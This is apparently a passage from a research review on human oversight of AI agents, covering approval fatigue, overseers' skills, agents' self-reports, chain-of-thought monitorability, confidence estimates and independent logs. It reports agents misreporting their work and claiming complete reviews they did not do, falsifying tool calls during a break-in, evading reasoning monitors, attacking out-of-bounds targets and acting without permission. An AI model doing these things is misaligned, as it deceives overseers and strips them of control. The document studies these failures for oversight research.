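Writing a separate version for each kind of reader is sensible, but the same overseer can need different levels of detail. An administrator approving a database move needs a short account of the plan, but needs the detailed record if two counts of customer records disagree. A summary that points to the relevant part of the record would be more useful to this person than separate versions.

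The "catch-22" in the title concerns when people ask for transparency. One participant said that transparency is essential for trust, but that prospective customers first want proof that the system works. They may ask for transparency only once they depend on the system. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. A detailed log can then help them find the cause, but it does little to help an overseer notice the failure in the first place.

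Several participants treated transparency mainly as a way to build trust, which is different from helping people reject wrong work. One had tested replies that included the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had considered letting users hide replies below a chosen percentage. This filter would help only if low-confidence replies were reliably worse, which the interviews did not measure.

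### Approval and interruption in usage records

Usage records avoid some of the problems of asking people to describe their own habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including many through its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic was reporting on a product it sells, and outsiders can't check its figures because the records are private.

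At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Blockchain News, new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

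The rise in interruptions might mean that experienced users have replaced routine approvals with more selective monitoring, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. The second person would interrupt more often even if both objected to the same actions.

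Anthropic sees signs of gradually increasing trust in the rise in automatic approval, but notes that some users may be changing the settings because they prefer to let the agent work more independently as they learn what it can do. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The approval data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. They may have differed from other users from the beginning.

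Neither figure measures how well users catch errors. If 10% of turns go wrong, a user who interrupts 9% of turns might be stopping nearly all the bad ones, or only turns that were going well. People may also interrupt to add something.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In August, the company announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default, and published figures to support the change. Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. They may examine plans more carefully, or may reject a plan simply to ask for changes.

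The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people approve without reading. If 2 of 200 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses 6 may have caught both or neither. To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

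The testers did poorly at detecting errors. This result may exaggerate the problem, because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that approval requests work badly. Even so, a large majority of testers approved commands that were meant to be obvious.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The decline is consistent with this, but people who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The experiment did not compare displays, so it can't show whether, for instance, a warning that a command was irreversible would have led more people to refuse it.

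### Whether overseeing agents wears down the necessary skills

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that current agent designs weaken the skills overseers need. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people who delegate their work get less practice, here at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and recognising mistakes, so they approve more work without examining it properly.

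The paper also suggests that if developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Overseers would then have even less reason to think critically. This could happen without any developer intending it, but the paper has no data showing that it has happened.

The evidence for the first part of the argument is mixed because it concerns three problems. Someone who misses an error after approving 50 requests may be bored or tired, and may recover after a break. Someone who hasn't programmed for a year may have lost the ability to recognise the error, and someone who has always relied on an agent may never have acquired it. Anthropic's test covers only the first problem.

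To show that overseeing agents causes a loss of skill, researchers would need to test the same people without an agent at different times and compare them with similar people who had not used one. The study of 17 developers, which the paper cites and Passi co-wrote, included only one interview with each person. The developers found an agent's code hard to understand, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their skills had declined. One participant compared reading it to reading someone else's handwriting, which is slower than reading your own even if you read well.

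The paper also cites a study in which people who used a language model to write essays had lower brain connectivity. This may be simply because they were doing less of the work themselves. Lower connectivity during the task would not establish that they write worse essays afterwards, let alone that they become worse at overseeing agents. The paper also cites broader research on lost skills, but much of it concerns other kinds of automation and AI use.

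Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't rule out adaptation. In the coding experiment described earlier, participants fixed more hidden defects after the researchers showed them how they had done on the first three tasks.

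They partly accept another objection, that better displays will solve the problem. They think better displays would help but could not prevent fatigue during long sessions or make up for an overseer's lack of expertise, so they also propose changes to working practices. Overseers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take breaks, move between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.

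They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. This could reveal poor checking whether the cause was boredom, haste or lost skill, and it would provide a count of missed errors, which interviews don't. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 items a week and one in 50 contains a planted error. If they caught 20 of the 40 planted errors they saw over ten weeks, their true detection rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

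Mitchell and colleagues recognise that planting errors to test overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge people's performance. Overseers might also learn to look for the kinds of errors their employer plants and pay less attention to others. Regular practice without AI avoids these drawbacks but takes working time, and its value depends more on whether overseers lose skill over the long term, for which the evidence is still weak.

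## Whether agents report their state, reasons and prospects accurately

In the simulator experiments, researchers designed the aid's display and knew which parts of it were true. But a language-model agent writes its own account of what it did, why it did it and how well the work is likely to turn out. A false account can mislead even a careful overseer, so several research groups have begun to test whether agents' accounts are accurate.

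### What the agent did

Researchers usually compare an agent's report with a record of its actions. They count the report as inaccurate if it conflicts with the record or claims something the record doesn't show, regardless of the quality of the work. They don't have to decide whether the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real programming sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of the 16,118 they found, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections of all kinds became less frequent, so objections to misreporting may not have become more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of programming tool separately, the rise was not statistically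 significant in either.

Developers complain only about the false claims they notice, so measuring how many reports are false requires checking reports that nobody complained about. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions against the record of the work. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%), and three or more in 57.

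These claims often accompanied real work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project. In another, an agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the old version.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported an observation such as a count or a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Users had caught all of these errors, so the sample probably underrepresents those that are hard to notice.

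An experiment can show whether false reports hide errors that matter. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted defects in the files. They asked each agent to review every file and describe what its review had covered. They counted a file as covered if the agent had read even one line that appeared nowhere else.

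| What happened | Runs (of 1,140) | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent left files out and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Agent left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents claimed 775 times that their review was complete, but at most 47% of those claims were true, since only 366 reviews were complete. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their overseers would at least have known to look further.

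The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. In the two model families they compared most closely, more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap. Requiring the agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents improved coverage, but when reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

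Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or modify other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did. An overseer with little time can therefore usually believe an agent that reports a failure, and should save most checks for reports of success.

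Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that only looks finished, because a grader who sees just a convincing summary can't tell whether the agent did the work described. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI has blamed a similar problem for false claims by o3, one of its older models, and reported reducing them by rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet its later GPT-5.6 models, which were in the experiment, claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

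Newer models may report more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol on about 54,000 simulated tasks from the company's own programming work. OpenAI's monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. This category includes overstated confidence and false claims of success, but it also covers other misbehaviour, so these figures are not rates of false reports.

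### Why the agent did it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The explanation in an agent's final report is separate text and may leave out things that appear in the chain of thought.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by giving it the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when it sees the hint, its reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic researchers used such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that models often left out hints they had used. The test covers only influences the experimenter knows about, so it can expose an omission but can't show that the reasoning is complete.

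An overseer can learn something from reasoning that is incomplete. What matters for catching misbehaviour is monitorability, meaning whether a person or a second model can detect the misbehaviour from the information available. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought:

- The model needs to write out its reasoning to do complex work.
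- People can read the reasoning.
- The reasoning reflects what the model actually computed.
- The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the reasoning reveals it.
- The monitor catches more with the reasoning than it would from the model's actions alone.

According to OpenAI, a model's actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour. They are less useful when the model deliberately does poor work, because the result may look the same as an honest mistake.

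OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what that reasoning contained. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that its evidence came largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

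So Astra seems to misbehave less, but its reasoning is a less reliable way to detect when it does. This also makes the comparison of minor misbehaviour above harder to interpret, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may flag fewer cases just because the reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's monitor for Astra's ordinary work also reads the model's actions, which should limit the problem.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported similar concerns. According to Davies and Bearman, DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic's concerns were about its most powerful models. None of the three companies published a measure for all five conditions, and their methods differ, so their models cannot be ranked.

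One reason for the decline may be that models need written reasoning less. In June, Gould and Ward (2026) estimated in *Think Fast* that GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. That task length had doubled roughly every year, and they projected that it would exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra may already have overtaken that trend. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the equivalent task length may have risen about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off, but a model that can do more without written reasoning can also leave more out of the reasoning it does write.

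Ordinary overseers often can't read a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what developers disclosed as of May, found that OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. An overseer who reads a summary needs the reasoning to be faithful and the summary to keep the part that matters.

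Despite these problems, written reasoning can give useful warnings. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running. In the AI Security Institute's simulated security tests, Astra often considered in its reasoning whether a target was out of bounds before attacking it anyway, so someone reading the reasoning in time could have stepped in.

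### How likely the agent is to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent estimate the chance that a separate copy of the same model would succeed at each of 100 difficult programming tasks. The agent made its first estimate from the task description and the existing code. It estimated again when the work was a quarter, half and three-quarters done, and after seeing the finished code.

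| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Before the work began, the estimates for Gemini averaged 99%. The other two models were also overconfident then, though less so than after they saw the finished code.

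The estimates fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, so the drop wasn't a useful warning. An overseer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a task that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

Seeing the finished code also seems to have given false reassurance. On one task, the estimating agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the work depended on a technical detail that would be hard to find. After seeing code that looked plausible, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Human reviewers of Magentic-UI similarly accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed sensible.

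Suppose a developer gives the GPT-5.2 Codex agent 100 tasks and sees, beside each finished piece of code, a forecast that it is 73% likely to be correct. If the developer accepts a faulty piece, it takes two hours to repair later. Checking a piece takes one hour and always catches a fault in time to avoid those repairs. The developer expects 27 faults and 54 hours of repairs, which is less than the 100 hours needed to check everything, so they accept all the code unchecked. In fact, 65 pieces are faulty and take 130 hours to repair. An accurate forecast of 35% would have led the developer to check everything and save 30 hours.

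The developer could learn from experience that "73%" means about 35%, but would still not know which pieces of code to check. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the estimate made after the work was higher for the success only about 58% of the time with GPT, 55% with Claude and 51% with Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates made before the work did slightly better for all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant.

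Suppose the same developer has time to check only 50 of the 100 pieces. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal spread, checking the 50 with the lowest estimates would find about 35 of the 65 faults, compared with 32 or 33 if the 50 were chosen at random. The aid's confidence labels in the earlier experiment with simulated vehicles were much more useful, because the researchers had made sure that most of the errors carried the less confident label.

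Developers have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may forecast better. The estimating agents couldn't run the code or see test results, so an agent that can test its own work might also do better. Even so, an overseer shouldn't rely on an agent's percentage until someone has compared that agent's forecasts with its results on similar tasks.

### Whether the agent asks at all

An agent can also leave its overseer uninformed by going ahead without asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this in October with ten models and 156 short scenarios. Each scenario contained an instruction, some background and a proposed action, and the model had to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a folder. The agent has more reason to ask before deleting the files permanently than before moving them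 to the bin, which is easy to undo.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often when it had to act than when it judged a proposed action. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The cause is unclear from this study because the two settings differed in several ways. When judging, the models saw a proposed action and a list of possible responses that included asking for permission. When acting, they had to work out the action themselves, and the instructions never mentioned permission. Perhaps a model recognises the need for permission when someone else mentions it but doesn't raise it unprompted. An agent that says in a test that it would ask for permission may not ask on a real task.

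Asking more questions would not always be better. Three computer-science students provided the human judgements for comparison, and they often disagreed about when the agent should ask. But every model chose to act in between 20% and 59% of the cases where most of the students would have stopped.

Written rules might help, but agents sometimes break them. The three models that Pochampally tested were 97% to 100% accurate when a written policy determined the right decision, though these were short tests with clear rules. In the real programming sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of the episodes. A rule such as "never delete the original without asking" is worth writing down, but denying the agent permission to delete is safer.

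Asking for permission also protects the overseer only if the agent waits for an answer. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra often tried to ask the user (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

### Evidence from outside the agent's report

The most direct replacement for an agent's account of its actions is a log written by other software. The program that runs the agent can record each command, its result, and the files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues found from such logs that many "complete" reviews had skipped files.

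However, a log can show that an action took place without showing that it achieved anything. In 18% of the runs in which an agent opened every file, it read less than half of the text. A log of the failed upload described earlier would have contained a successful upload command. To notice the failure, the overseer would have had to compare the command's destination with the one the user wanted. Logs are even less help with reasons and forecasts, because they only record what has already happened.

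The agent must also be unable to alter the log, because a log it can write to is partly a self-report, even if it looks like a technical record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

A second model can compare the report with the log, which may be too long for a person to read. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that extracts each claim from a report and looks for evidence in the preceding log. They compared it with the same model given only a general request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for 2,356 claims.

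| | Unfaithful claims found (of 484) | Accurate claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) |
|---|---|---|
| General request | 289 | 78 |
| Specialised checker | 421 | 42 |

The specialised checker was better on both counts, so it improved sensitivity and did not merely flag more claims. About 21% of all claims were unfaithful, compared with 3% of those it left unflagged. An overseer could use it to decide where to look first, although it still missed 63 unfaithful claims. The researchers scored it against their own annotations, so the results also depend on their judgement of what the records supported.

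A second model is much less reliable at predicting whether work will succeed than at checking a report, at least in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Checking a report is easier because the evidence is often in the record, whereas predicting whether code works may require running it.

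Asking the second model to look for faults reduced its overconfidence. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code (11 and 12 points), so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for bad code, which would make them more useful for finding errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. The more critical review also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

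Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can collect activations from known examples of, for example, honest and deceptive answers, and train a small program called a probe to tell them apart. The probe can then check for the same pattern while the agent works, regardless of what the agent writes.

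OpenAI lists activation-based monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, but has not presented it as a replacement for reading the chain of thought. A probe may fail in situations unlike its training examples, and it is hard to verify what the pattern it detects means. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal workings. Most customers of a commercial model don't have that access, so they would have to rely on the developer's readings.

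Even a good probe for deception would not reveal an honest mistake, such as losing customer records while moving a database.
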